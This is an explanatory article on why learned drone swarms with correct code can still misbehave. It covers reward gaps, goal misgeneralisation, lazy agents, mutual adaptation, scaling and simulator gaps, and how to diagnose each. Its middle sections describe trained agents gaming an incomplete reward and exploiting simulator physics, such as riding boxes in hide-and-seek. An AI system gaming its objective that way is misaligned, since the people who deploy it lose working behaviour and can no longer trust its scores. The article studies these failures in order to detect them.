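# Diagnosing unexpected learned behaviour in drone swarms whose code is correct

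## Learned drone swarms and what correct code covers

A drone swarm is a group of uncrewed aircraft that fly as a collective, usually with no pilot steering any individual aircraft. In some swarms, a neural network determines each aircraft's next move. The network is a mathematical function with a thousand or more adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training program has set by trial and error in simulation. The function that turns a drone's observations into its next action is called its policy. Because no programmer writes the weights, a swarm can run software that does what its programmers meant and still fly in a way that nobody intended. Tracing such behaviour to its source differs from ordinary debugging because the program may contain no incorrect line of code.

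### Choreographed, rule-based and learned swarms

The swarms most people have seen are light shows, in which each drone generally follows a stored path. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) investigated a show of 500 drones held over Melbourne's Docklands on 14 July 2023. According to the ATSB's *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm*, each drone independently followed its own timed waypoints and light changes, flying as little as 1.5 metres from the next with no collision-avoidance sensors. The drones in such a show stay apart only while each is in the right place at the right time. At Docklands, the wind reached more than twice the manufacturer's limit, drones drifted out of position and collided, and 427 of the 500 fell into the harbour.

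At a drone show in Orlando in December 2024, the known errors were made during preparation. The *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) records that the crew had not sent the file with the final flight paths and that the show's position was off by 7 degrees. Drones collided, and one of them seriously injured a child. The failure at the Vivid Sydney festival on 25 May 2026 has no official cause yet. The ATSB (2026) counts 89 drones lost and expects to finish its investigation in the last quarter of the year. In a statement quoted in Australian Aviation's *Vivid Sydney drone show on ice after 89 plunge into Darling Harbour*, the operator, SkyMagic, blames an "unforeseen change in the radio frequency" that degraded the drones' positioning and set off failsafe landings. This is the company's account of its own accident, but it is consistent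 with Tomlin (2026), *Drone Shows Look Simple. They Are Not*, which describes drones flying pre-programmed paths that depend heavily on stable positioning and communications.

A rule-based swarm reacts to its surroundings in ways that programmers have written down. *Flocking algorithm for autonomous flying robots* (2013) gives the usual rules, which go back to Craig Reynolds's work on flocking. Each unit keeps its distance from others at short range and turns its velocity towards the average velocity of its neighbours, and some constraint on position keeps the flock together. *Outdoor flocking and formation flight with autonomous aerial robots* (2014) presented what it called the first decentralised flock of multicopters to fly stably outdoors, with up to ten aircraft. Decentralised here means that every drone navigates for itself, using information it receives from others nearby.

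Flocks of this kind show emergent behaviour, meaning patterns of the whole swarm that no single drone's instructions describe. Such behaviour doesn't require a neural network. In the field experiment in *Flocking phase transition and threat responses in bio-inspired autonomous drone swarms* (2025), ten drones alternated between two collective states, swarming and schooling.

People don't always choose the numbers in the rules by hand. *Learning Vision-based Cohesive Flight in Drone Swarms* (2018) describes a flock of 30 quadrotors (aircraft with four rotors), then the largest decentralised one, whose designers used an evolutionary algorithm to search for the best parameters. This search resembles learning, but each tuned parameter has an assigned meaning in a formula that a person wrote, unlike a weight in a neural network. An engineer who dislikes the flock's spacing therefore knows which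 term to look at.

In a learned swarm, the network takes the place of the formula.

### One control step

Batra, Huang and colleagues trained an early and well-documented learned swarm in simulation, then flew it on small real quadrotors (*Decentralized Control of Quadrotor Swarms with End-to-end Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021). At every step, a simulated drone with six neighbours in view receives an observation, which is a list of numbers. Eighteen of them give its position relative to its goal, its velocity, its orientation and its rate of rotation. Another 36 give the six neighbours' relative positions and velocities.

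One part of the network condenses the drone's own state and another part condenses the neighbourhood. A last stage combines the two into four numbers, one for each motor. The program adds a little randomness to these four, which lets training try out variations, and then converts each resulting value *a* into a thrust *f*:

*f* = ½ (clip(*a*, −1, 1) + 1)

The clip function limits values to the range from −1 to 1, so *f* runs from 0 (no thrust) to 1 (full thrust). The drone and its neighbours move, which changes the next observation, and the cycle repeats. This cycle ran 100 times a second in the simulator and 500 times a second on the real aircraft. In other learned swarms, the network outputs a velocity command and a conventional controller drives the motors.

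This chain contains no rule for passing another drone, but the trained network had learned something like one. The best-performing version gives each neighbour an importance score, and the scores add up to 1. Batra and colleagues took a snapshot of four drones while two pairs were swapping places, and found that one drone's network scored the neighbour on a collision course with it at 0.61. When they set all relative velocities in the observation to zero, the scores became much more even. So the network had learned to rank neighbours by how they were approaching as well as by their distance, and that ranking existed only in the weights.

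### Training together, acting separately

The weights come from multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), which trains several agents at once by trial and error to raise a numerical score, the reward. The reward stands in for what the designers want. Batra and colleagues gave each drone a reward with three parts:

*r* = *r*<sub>pos</sub> + *r*<sub>col</sub> + *r*<sub>aux</sub>

The first part subtracts points in proportion to the drone's distance from its target. The second subtracts points for each new collision with another drone, and for coming closer to a neighbour than twice the size of the drone's frame. The third mainly discourages spinning, tilting and heavy use of the motors, which helps a beginner network learn to hover at all. The coefficients fix the exchange rate between these aims. A metre of distance costs 1 point per second and a collision costs 5 points, so one collision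 costs as much as five seconds spent a metre off target. (This ignores discounting: training counts later rewards for less than earlier ones.)

At the start the weights are random and the drones cannot fly. The training program runs the simulation, records each drone's observations, actions and rewards, and shifts the weights slightly so that actions that turned out better than expected become more likely. A second network, the critic, sets that expectation by estimating how much reward will follow from a given situation. Some MARL systems give the critic the state of the whole swarm. Batra and colleagues restricted theirs to the same local information as the policy, because a critic that takes in every drone becomes unwieldy as the swarm grows. Neither kind of critic is used in flight. The drones train together, and then each acts separately on its own observation.

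Batra and colleagues' notation has a single policy with no index for individual drones, so every drone apparently runs an identical copy of one network. Sharing weights makes training efficient, because every drone's experience improves the same network, but any oddity in the weights is also present in every drone. The drones still act differently at any moment because they observe different things.

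Emergent behaviour has a wider meaning in such a swarm because the pattern isn't specified in any single drone's reward either. When the team sent a moving obstacle through a formation, the swarm broke up to let it pass and then formed again. Each drone's reward covered its own distance, collisions and motion, with no term for opening or closing a gap.

To prepare the policy for real aircraft, the simulator added delay and noise to the motors and errors to the measurements. The physical drones were Crazyflie 2.0s, a small open-source model. The network they carried had only about a thousand parameters and ran on a microcontroller. Up to eight drones, split into two teams, swapped places without any retraining. An external motion-capture system gave each drone its own position and those of its neighbours, which is a considerable help but isn't available at outdoor sites.

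### What has followed, and what is in the field

Later work has removed much of that help. In *LEARN* (2025), six Crazyflies used onboard range sensors and computers to avoid obstacles and one another, and almost never collided. *Communication-Free Collective Navigation for a Swarm of UAVs* (2026) used laser ranging instead, with no communication between aircraft, and its five drones flew through indoor obstacle courses and a stand of low trees, all running a single policy. In *Decentralized End-to-End Multi-AAV Pursuit Using Predictive Spatio-Temporal Observation via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), drones running a learned policy encircled a fleeing drone outdoors, although they got its position from shared position estimates rather than detecting it themselves. In *Safe and Scalable Multi-Drone Payload Transport via CBF-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), teams larger than any in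 training carried a load on cables in real flights, with movement limited to two dimensions.

*Probabilistic Energy Modeling Unifies Versatile Swarm Control* (2026) makes the broadest claim so far. One policy handled six classes of mission, from racing to patrol, on two types of aircraft without retraining. In simulated crossings of obstacle fields, it succeeded in 96 to 100 per cent of cases, with between 10 and 100 drones. The policies' own developers ran these demonstrations, mostly on courses they set up themselves. *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (2025) is more cautious. Drones trained by racing one another flew well on real tracks, but the paper concludes that performance against unfamiliar opponents is hard to predict, since each drone's flight depends on what the other does. In a swarm, each drone's flight can depend on many others.

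Outside research, choreographed swarms already fly in public light shows, while the British Army is still experimenting with swarms for tasks such as reconnaissance. Dstl, the British defence ministry's science laboratory, announced in 2026 that the Army had completed eight weeks of experiments with a swarm of eight drones, with more trials planned for 2026 and 2027. Dstl credits a decade of research in AI, autonomy and swarming but does not say how the drones choose their movements, so the trial is no evidence that trained policies are in service. In *When drones learn from each other*, Dorigo and Heinrich (2026) describe an imagined fleet that enters an unknown disaster zone, maps it, finds survivors and divides up the work with no central computer. They say that today's swarms cannot yet adapt together like that in real-world conditions.

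Investigators have not traced any of the three accidents described above to trained weights. The Docklands findings concern wind, the Orlando findings concern a missing file, and the Sydney investigation is unfinished. Most of the evidence on misbehaviour caused by trained weights comes from simulation and laboratory robots.

### What "the code is correct" claims

Somewhere in the flight software of a learned swarm there is a line equivalent to this:

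`action = network(observation, weights)`

The design of the network defines a function *F*, which gives an action for any observation *o* and any weights *w*. The line is correct if the computer returns *F*(*o*, *w*) for every *o* and every *w*. That is a demanding standard, but careful engineers can meet it. Because the standard covers weights that crash the drones as well as weights that fly them well, meeting it does not imply what people care about, which is that the swarm does its job with these particular weights, on these sites and among these neighbours.

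Batra and colleagues trained a policy with eight drones, where each drone had 0.02 collisions per minute. When they used the same weights in a simulated swarm of 128, collisions rose to 8.63 per drone per minute. The form of the observation had not changed either, because each drone still observed six neighbours. Batra and colleagues attributed the rise to the drones meeting situations very different from those in training. They then trained the policy for another 200 million steps in the larger swarm, which changed the network's weights but required no correction to the program, and collisions fell to 1.37 per drone per minute.

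Correct code still matters because it rules out ordinary bugs. These can occur anywhere in a learned swarm's codebase, which includes the flight software, the simulator, the training program and the code that runs the network. A programmer can load last month's weights, pass on a neighbour's position in the wrong coordinates, or reverse a sign in the reward. Each of these mistakes can make the drones fly bizarrely, and each can be fixed in the code. Engineers should rule out such bugs first, but showing that the program is correct doesn't explain the swarm's behaviour, which needs separate evidence.

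### An invented case: the search that leaves wedges

In this invented case, eight drones with shared weights search a square site, and their task is to pass over as much of it as possible. In training, the launch pad was always at the edge of the site. The swarm covers 96 per cent of the ground in tests, and its owners deploy it.

In the field, the launch pad is at the centre of the search area. The drones take off, fly outwards and circle the perimeter, leaving wedges of the interior unsearched. Coverage falls from 96 to 71 per cent, but no drone crashes or reports a fault. The engineers review the code and find that the drones carry the right weights, their position data is accurate, and every command from the network reaches the motors unchanged.

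The position of the launch pad is the obvious difference between training and the field, so it is a reasonable first possible cause to examine. Investigators would still need to find out what the drones are responding to when they turn outwards, which part of the training taught them to do so, and whether one drone would do the same with the other seven on the ground.

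## How training produces unintended swarm behaviour

The training program in the search example did what its programmers wrote. At least seven mechanisms can make such a program produce a swarm that misbehaves, and the right repair depends on which one is responsible. Much of the evidence comes from video games and grid mazes, and evidence from drones is identified as such.

### An incomplete reward or an exploitable simulator

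Training favours any behaviour that raises the reward, including behaviour that ruins something the reward doesn't measure. Suppose a search swarm earns a point for every square metre of ground that enters a drone's camera view, regardless of how much detail the image shows. A camera takes in more ground from higher up, so drones that happen to climb score better. The training program then makes climbing more likely, and the finished swarm surveys the site from too high for any image to show a missing person.

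Leaving a term out of the reward can lead to more collisions. The *LEARN* project, which flew six Crazyflies with onboard sensors, used a reward that included penalties based on a safety filter, a calculation of how close a drone is to a state in which avoiding a collision is no longer guaranteed. *LEARN* compared policies trained with and without those penalties on a simulated task in which eight drones swap sides through a field of obstacles. Without the penalties, collisions between drones rose from 0.100 to 0.260, as a fraction of the number of drones. With a simpler critic, they rose from 0.058 to 0.115.

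Agents in training also find moves that a simulator allows but its designers never considered. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes a well-known example from OpenAI, in which teams of simulated agents played hide-and-seek. Hiders earned 1 point while all of them were out of sight and lost 1 while a seeker could see any of them. Seekers earned the opposite. The arena contained boxes and ramps, but agents earned no points for touching them.

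After about 25 million games, the hiders had learned to build shelters out of boxes. Another 75 million games later, the seekers had learned to push ramps against the shelters and climb in, and within 10 million more the hiders learned to drag the ramps away and lock them in place. The researchers expected development to stop there. But after 380 million games in total, seekers began climbing from a locked ramp onto a box and riding the box to the shelter. This worked because the simulator let an agent apply a force to itself even when it was not touching the ground, so an agent gripping the box beneath it could move the box along with itself.

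A variant in which hiders had to protect food also surprised the researchers, who had hoped the hiders would build one large fort around the food. Instead, the hiders used the preparation period, when seekers cannot move, to push the seekers into a corner and wall them in, which earned reward just as well.

Exploits like these already appear in training and earn a high reward. An investigator can therefore find them by watching the simulator, although the reward curve may not reveal them. In hide-and-seek, the hiders' reward kept falling even after they had learned to stop box-riding. Baker and colleagues instead tracked how far the boxes and ramps moved, and box-riding showed up as a slight increase in box movement during the main part of the game. That statistic helps only if someone has thought to measure box movement, and it doesn't show the direction in which the boxes moved.

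### Goal misgeneralisation

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them to pursue a goal that matched the intended one only during training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations. It defines the failure as occurring when an agent in new conditions earns little of the reward it was trained on, *R*, but acts capably, as if it were maximising a different reward, *R*′.

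The researchers' main demonstration used CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else earns points. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places, the trained agent still dodged the enemies and jumped the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end. It missed the coin less often than a policy that couldn't see it would have, so the coin still had some influence on its behaviour.

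The reward in CoinRun was correct, since it rewarded the agent only for collecting the coin. But the training program adjusts the network's weights using the points the agent earns, and on the training levels, a reward for reaching the right-hand end would have given the same points at almost the same times. Using that wrong reward by mistake would therefore have produced much the same network. A correct reward can't determine which goal the network learns unless training includes situations where the two goals earn different points.

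When the intended and unintended goals earn the same reward in training, which one the agent learns depends on which is easier to learn. Langosco and colleagues expect it to learn the unintended goal when that goal uses simpler features or yields reward more often along the way. In another of their experiments, the agent was rewarded only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key helped. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys earned it nothing.

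Varied training helps, but the amount needed differs between tasks. In CoinRun, randomly placing the coin in 2 per cent of training levels greatly improved the results. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate paper with a similar title, repeated the experiment and found that scattering coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. Mazes required more variation. An agent trained to find cheese near the upper right corner kept relying on location until the region where the cheese could appear was quite large. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proved that a policy with the wrong goal can still score almost perfectly if training rarely includes situations where the wrong goal and the intended one call for different behaviour, so a few such situations may not be enough in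 general.

The search example could be a case of this kind. A policy that had learned to fly away from the launch pad would pass its tests when the pad was at the edge of the site, because the drones would cross unsearched ground. With the pad in the middle, the same policy would send every drone to the perimeter. The drones' competence suggests this explanation, because they fly smoothly, keep their distance and report no fault, whereas a policy that couldn't cope with the new site would be more likely to wander, stall or crash.

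An observer cannot tell from competent flight alone which wrong goal the network has learned. Researchers needed further experiments to conclude that the CoinRun agent was probably heading right rather than heading for a tall wall. A search drone that ends up at the perimeter might likewise be moving away from the pad, towards the boundary or away from its neighbours.

### Underspecification

The CoinRun agents made the same mistake whatever the random seed, but in other tasks the seed can determine the outcome. Training is underspecified when it can produce many networks that score equally well in testing but behave differently elsewhere. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) raised this as a problem for machine learning in general.

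For example, the same training program could produce two policies, A and B, from different seeds. Policy A dodges a neighbour when the gap between them falls below 1 metre. Policy B dodges when the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) falls below 1 second. In training, drones always approached one another at about 1 metre per second. At that speed, both conditions become true at the same moment, so A and B produce the same flights and scores.

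In the field, the swarm flies in a slow formation and two drones drift together at 0.2 metres per second. Policy A reacts with 1 metre to spare. Policy B lets the gap shrink to 20 centimetres, and a gust could close that. But if two drones approach at 3 metres per second, B starts to dodge 3 metres out, while A leaves itself a third of a second. Each policy is the safer one in some conditions, and nothing in the tests gave the engineers a reason to prefer either. (Real networks contain nothing as tidy as these two rules, which makes the difference harder to see.)

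Engineers can check for underspecification by training several policies that differ only in their random seeds and flying them all in the new conditions. If the policies get similar test scores but behave differently in the field, the task was underspecified and the swarm's behaviour depended partly on chance.

Agreement between the seeds would prove less, because policies can agree even when training leaves the choice open. In CoinRun, an example of goal misgeneralisation, heading for the coin and heading for the right-hand end fitted the training data equally well, but something in the network or the training method favoured the same one every time. Ten policies trained with ten seeds could likewise all send the search drones to the perimeter.

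### Shared rewards and lazy agents

Designers often give every drone in a team the same reward to encourage cooperation. *LEARN*'s training reward, for example, adds up the performance of all the drones, and *LEARN* credits this with helping whole teams to finish. But *Potential-based Credit Assignment for Cooperative RL-based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) points out that when the reward is shared, a badly behaving agent also receives reward for the good work of the others. This can produce a lazy agent, a team member that has learned to contribute little.

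A small calculation shows how idling can pay. Suppose two drones search a field and each receives the full team reward. One drone searching alone earns the team 10 points. Two drones earn 12, because much of the ground they cover overlaps. Each drone that searches also loses 3 points of its own for using its motors. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, study rewards of this form, a shared reward minus a private cost of effort. One drone's score is then:

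| | The other drone searches | The other drone idles |
|---|---|---|
| **This drone searches** | 12 − 3 = 9 | 10 − 3 = 7 |
| **This drone idles** | 10 | 0 |

Each drone scores more by idling when the other searches (10 against 9), and more by searching when the other idles (7 against 0). Training can therefore settle on one drone searching and the other idling. Neither can then raise its own score by switching, although together they score 17 points and would score 18 if both searched.

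Laziness can develop even without a motor penalty. Suppose one drone learned to search early in training, so the team already earns 10 points. When the other drone, still clumsy, tries to help, it adds 2 points 30% of the time and gets in the way 70% of the time, which loses the team 2 points. The team then averages 10 + 0.3 × 2 − 0.7 × 2 = 9.2 points, less than it earns when the clumsy drone does nothing, so training makes doing nothing more likely. Helping would raise the team's average above 10 only if the drone succeeded more than half the time, and it gets no practice while idle.

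*Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this trap with a football team whose weaker player learns to stop shooting. In the paper's experiments with pairs of agents in grid mazes, a single learner that controlled both agents could end up with one active and the other lazy. Agents that learn separately cannot determine precisely how much each of them contributed to a joint reward, and they struggle to tell a teammate's experiments from random changes in their surroundings, according to *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023).

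If drones share weights and their inputs include no identity number, swapping two drones' observations swaps their actions, so no particular aircraft can be the lazy one. Sunehag and colleagues recommend this arrangement partly for that reason. The shared network might still learn to let the drone at the back of a formation idle, whichever aircraft that is. An investigator could swap two aircraft and see whether the idling stays with the position or follows the aircraft.

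In flight records, laziness appears as an uneven division of work. This alone is weak evidence, since a drone that waits in reserve may be doing something useful. A better test is to remove the idle drone and see whether the team's score falls. In *Discovering Causality for Efficient Cooperation in Multi-Agent Environments*, Pina, De Silva and Artaud (2023) look for a causal link between each agent's observations and the team's reward, and treat a missing link as a sign of laziness. In *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, Grupen (2023) detects lazy agents by looking inside the policy.

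### Mutual adaptation

Drones that train together adapt to one another's behaviour as well as to the task. As each drone's policy changes, so do the conditions the others face, until the group settles into behaviour that works for that particular group.

Two drones that meet head-on pass safely if both move to their own right or both move to their own left. Suppose one training run settles on right and another on left, and both swarms pass every test. The operator then updates half the fleet, and a drone with the new weights meets one with the old weights. One moves to its right and the other to its left, which is the same side because they face opposite directions, so they collide even though neither set of weights is faulty. When all the drones share weights, the habit can go unnoticed for a long time, because each drone trained only with copies of itself.

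Partners can also come to depend on each other's effort. Qu and colleagues give an example with two robots that push an object towards a target at distance *ā*. If the robots push with forces *a*₁ and *a*₂, the shared reward is −½(*a*₁ + *a*₂ − *ā*)², which is highest when the forces add up to *ā*, and each robot pays ½*a*² for its own effort. The best force for the first robot is then

*a*₁ = (*ā* − *a*₂) / 2

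and the same holds for the second with the roles exchanged. Both conditions are met when each robot pushes with a force of *ā*/3. For a target of 3, each pushes with a force of 1, and together they fall somewhat short. Now replace one robot with a partner that hardly pushes at all. The best response would be to push with a force of 1.5, but a policy with fixed weights that never met such a partner may carry on at 1, and the pair manages only a third of what the task needs.

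Qu and colleagues attribute failures with new partners to this kind of free-riding combined with a lack of robustness to changes in a partner's behaviour. They address this by training each agent against plausible departures from its partner's usual behaviour. On several benchmarks, none involving drones, these agents worked more reliably with unfamiliar partners than agents trained by a standard method, although the extra caution lowered performance in some games.

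Mixing policies from separate training runs in one swarm tests for mutual adaptation. If each original swarm flies well but the mixed swarm doesn't, the fault lies in how the policies work together, and studying either policy alone may never reveal it.

### A different number of drones

Adding drones to a swarm can put its policy in unfamiliar situations, even if the site, the aircraft and the weights stay the same. In *LEARN*, each drone's policy receives the positions and velocities of its two nearest neighbours. That may be enough in a small swarm, but in a crowd a drone can dodge both neighbours and move into the path of a third that it doesn't observe. Its dodge also forces other drones to react, and their reactions disturb more drones.

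*LEARN* tested its policy in simulation with 8, 12, 16 and 24 quadrotors. When the drones had to swap sides through obstacles, collisions between quadrotors rose from about 9 per 100 drones in the smallest swarm (0.089) to 28 per 100 in the largest (0.281). *LEARN* calls the rise sublinear, meaning slower than the growth of the swarm, but that depends on the starting figure. Tripling the swarm multiplied the collision rate by 3.2, or by 2.8 if one starts from the 0.100 that *LEARN* gives for eight drones in its main comparison.

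On an easier task, flying straight across the obstacle field, the share of drones that arrived without a collision fell from 97.5 to 88.2 per cent when the swarm grew to 24 drones. The share of runs in which *every* drone arrived safely fell much further, from 88 to 16 per cent. Part of that second fall occurred because more drones had to succeed in each run. If each of the 24 drones had kept its 97.5 per cent chance of success, and they failed independently, all of them would have arrived in about 54 per cent of runs (0.975 to the power of 24). The actual figure was 16 per cent, so adding drones also made the individual drones less reliable.

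*LEARN* doesn't state how many drones trained together, so its largest swarm may or may not have exceeded the number used in training. Clearer evidence comes from Batra and colleagues' policy, which trained with eight drones and collided far more often in a simulated swarm of 128. Both papers describe their larger swarms as denser, so neither result shows whether the number of drones or the crowding was responsible. An engineer could test this by enlarging the site along with the swarm. If the collisions disappear, crowding was responsible.

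A swarm can have a low collision rate even when it is performing badly. One of the conventional planning programs that *LEARN* used for comparison had far fewer collisions when run with 24 drones because it stalled and could not start planning their paths.

### Differences between simulator and world

Training fits a policy to its simulator, including whatever the simulator leaves out. In a simulator without delay, for instance, a drone always receives its neighbours' current positions and can learn to turn away at the last moment. If the real position data arrive 0.1 seconds late, two drones closing at 2 metres per second are 20 centimetres nearer to each other than their observations indicate. Each turns too late and then too sharply. Its neighbours also react too late to the swerve, and the whole formation begins to sway.

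Delay doesn't always cause more collisions. When *LEARN* cut the rate at which simulated drones exchanged positions from 50 times a second to 5, collisions in the swapping task did not increase (0.089 before, 0.061 after). The drones averaged less than 1 metre per second, and at half a metre per second a neighbour moves only 10 centimetres between updates, roughly the width of a Crazyflie. *LEARN* warns that sudden changes of velocity, such as when a drone bounces off an obstacle, could raise the risk at very low update rates.

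A simulator can easily leave out the airflow between drones. A quadrotor stays up by pushing air down, and another drone flying through that air can lose height. The basic flight equation in *LEARN* includes gravity and the drone's own thrust and drag, but no term for air from a neighbour. In a simulator built on such an equation, passing underneath another drone is as safe as passing beside it, so training does not discourage it. Real drones with that policy might drop whenever they passed beneath one another. The six real drones in *LEARN* almost never collided, so the omission evidently did little harm at that scale and in those flights.

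Simulated sensors have similar gaps. *LEARN*'s training simulator did not model how another drone would appear to the range sensors. In real flight, a neighbour would have produced readings that were absent from training, so the flight software sets such readings to the 2-metre maximum. The team also randomly varied the simulated motion, observations and actions so that the policy would tolerate differences between real aircraft.

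One result in *LEARN* suggests that a policy can depend strongly on simulator settings that are not part of its task, such as the physics of a crash. When the team trained a version with harsher and more variable simulated collisions, the share of runs in which all eight drones arrived safely fell from 0.88 to 0.02 on the straight course and from 0.48 to 0.04 in the swapping task.

When an inaccurate simulator causes the problem, the same weights produce different behaviour in simulation and in real flight, even with the same number of drones and the same starting positions. Engineers can then add the suspected missing effect to the simulator without retraining. If the simulated swarm starts to sway or drop like the real one, that is good evidence that the missing effect matters.

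### Telling the mechanisms apart

One symptom can have several causes. The unsearched wedges in the search example might come from a learned habit of flying away from the launch pad, from a chance difference between seeds, or from each drone leaving the interior for the others to search. Mechanisms can also combine, as when a larger swarm exposes a flaw in the simulated airflow. The last column of the table therefore gives an observation or test that would favour one explanation over the others.

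| Mechanism | Typical collective symptom | What would distinguish it |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete reward or exploitable simulator | The swarm scores highly by doing something useless, unsafe or physically impossible | The behaviour already appears in the training conditions and earns a high reward there |
| Goal misgeneralisation | The drones fly competently to the wrong places | The behaviour appears when conditions separate the intended goal from a substitute, and fades if training includes such conditions |
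| Underspecification | Swarms with equal test scores behave differently in the field | Changing only the training seed changes the behaviour in the field |
| Lazy agents | A few drones do most of the work while others hover or trail behind | Removing an idle drone hardly lowers the team's score |
| Mutual adaptation | Drones collide or hesitate when they meet unfamiliar partners | Each swarm flies well by itself, but a mixture of the two does not |
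| A different number of drones | Collisions and blockages spread as the swarm grows | Failures per drone rise with swarm size while the weights and the task stay the same |
| Differences between simulator and world | The swarm sways, drops or reacts late in real flight | The same weights and starting positions work in simulation until engineers add the missing effect |

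## Why code review and functional tests miss it

In the search example, the swarm passed its tests at sites with the launch pad at the edge, and the engineers later reviewed the code and found nothing wrong. Both results were accurate, but neither gave anyone a reason to expect that the swarm would leave wedges unsearched, because the review covered only the program and the tests didn't include other launch pad positions.

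### Review, unit tests and code coverage

In a code review, engineers compare what a program does with what its programmers meant it to do. This works for the reward formula, the coordinate conversion and the line that loads the weights, because a reviewer can work out what each should do. But a reviewer who sees that one of the weights is −0.37 has nothing to compare it with, because nobody meant it to have any particular value.

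A unit test runs one piece of a program on a chosen input and compares the output with a known right answer. Engineers can separately calculate what the network should output for a given observation and set of weights, then check that the flight software returns the same numbers. This doesn't show whether the resulting action is good, because nobody has worked out the right action for most observations. The right action is clear enough to test in a few cases, such as when a neighbour is half a metre ahead and closing fast, but each of those tests checks the policy at a single observation.

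Code coverage is the share of a program's lines that run during testing. In ordinary software, low coverage is a useful warning because a line that no test has run may contain a bug. The program for a neural network has few lines, and nearly all of them run every time. A common type of unit, simplified here to two inputs *o*<sub>1</sub> and *o*<sub>2</sub>, calculates

*h* = max(0, *w*<sub>1</sub>*o*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*o*<sub>2</sub> + *b*)

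where *w*<sub>1</sub>, *w*<sub>2</sub> and *b* are weights. The computer does the same multiplications and additions whether the drone is hovering alone or about to hit another, so a single control step can bring coverage to 100 per cent.

Each observation in Batra and colleagues' swarm contained 54 numbers. Even if each number could only be high or low, there would be 2<sup>54</sup> combinations, and a drone making 100 decisions a second would need about 5.7 million years to go through them. Many of those combinations would never occur in flight, but code coverage reaches 100% after the first combination, so it doesn't measure how many others the tests have tried.

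Code coverage is a poor guide to swarm behaviour, even in swarms without neural networks. *SWARMFLAWFINDER* (Jung, Ahad and colleagues, 2022) tested four hand-written swarm algorithms and found that coverage stayed much the same between very different tests. Swarm programs run the same loop repeatedly, and the drones behave differently mostly because the values in the loop differ.

### What a clean record establishes

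Simulated missions and flight trials test the weights along with the program. Engineers can run thousands of simulated missions, each showing what the swarm does in one set of conditions. Flight trials add real air, motors and sensors, but they take time and put aircraft at risk, so engineers usually run far fewer of them.

Suppose that engineers fly a swarm 300 times without a failure. If each flight fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)<sup>300</sup>. That chance falls to 5 per cent when

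*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/300</sup> ≈ 0.0099

After 300 flights without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as about 1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. A swarm that fails in one flight out of 200 has a 22 per cent chance of completing all 300 without a failure. The upper limit after *n* clean flights is roughly 3/*n*, so showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean flights. A simulator can run that many, but the result applies only to simulated flights.

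The limit on the failure rate also applies only to the weights and conditions tested. Retraining changes the weights, so the flight count starts again from zero. Even 30,000 flights from the edge of a site would put no limit on the failure rate from the centre, where policies with equal test scores may behave differently.

The number of drones matters too, because *n* drones form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Suppose each pair has a 0.001 chance per flight of a bad encounter, and that the pairs are independent. The chance of at least one bad encounter is then 1 − 0.999<sup>*n*(*n* − 1)/2</sup>:

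| Drones | Pairs | Chance of at least one bad encounter |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 28 | 2.8% |
| 16 | 120 | 11.3% |
| 32 | 496 | 39.1% |

A risk that is hard to detect in a small swarm can therefore matter in a large one. If the risk per pair were ten times lower, an eight-drone swarm would have a 43 per cent chance of completing 300 flights without a bad encounter. A 32-drone swarm with the same risk per pair would have a bad encounter in 4.8 per cent of its flights.

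Real pairs are not independent. One drone's dodge can set off others, so bad encounters tend to come in bursts. All the pairs also fly in the same weather, and the drones often run the same weights. Suppose the risk per pair is zero on 99 days out of 100, and 0.1 on the remaining day, when the wind is unlike anything in training. The average is still 0.001. With eight drones, only about 0.9 per cent of flights would now include a bad encounter, but about 95 per cent of flights on days with the unfamiliar wind would. A trial held only on the other days would record no failures however long it went on.

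The table also keeps the risk per pair at 0.001 as the swarm grows, although crowding may raise it. If the risk per pair doubled, the figure for 32 drones would be 63 per cent. If the site grew with the swarm, many pairs would never come near each other and the risk per pair would probably fall. Tests with eight drones can't show whether it will rise or fall in a larger swarm.

### Passing one test and failing another

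Engineers often add disturbances to simulated missions, such as noise in the position data. Testing would take much less work if a swarm that withstood one kind of disturbance also withstood the others. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025) examines whether this happens.

Li and colleagues used 18 tasks in four environments: six with a quadrotor swarm, six with a pair of robot hands, three in traffic control and three in power grid voltage control. They call these environments "real-world" because the environments model real robots or use real data, but all the experiments ran in simulators. In the quadrotor tasks, drones held formations, swapped places among obstacles, or flew in two groups that passed through each other.

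Li and colleagues varied 15 hyperparameters, settings that designers choose before training, such as how far each update may shift the weights. Changing one at a time gave 34 versions. They trained each version with five seeds and evaluated it in 27 ways: once undisturbed, 13 times during a disturbance, and 13 times after a disturbance had ended, starting from the state it had left the agents in. They call performance during a disturbance "robustness" and performance afterwards "resilience". They count 82,620 experiments in total (5 seeds × 27 evaluations × 18 tasks × 34 versions), but most are repeated evaluations of the same 3,060 combinations of seed, task and version.

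Of the 13 disturbances, six affected what agents observed, six affected their actions, and one changed the surroundings, for example the size and density of the obstacles. The first 12 ranged from random noise to attacks that a second learning program had optimised, and each type affected either all the agents or just one.

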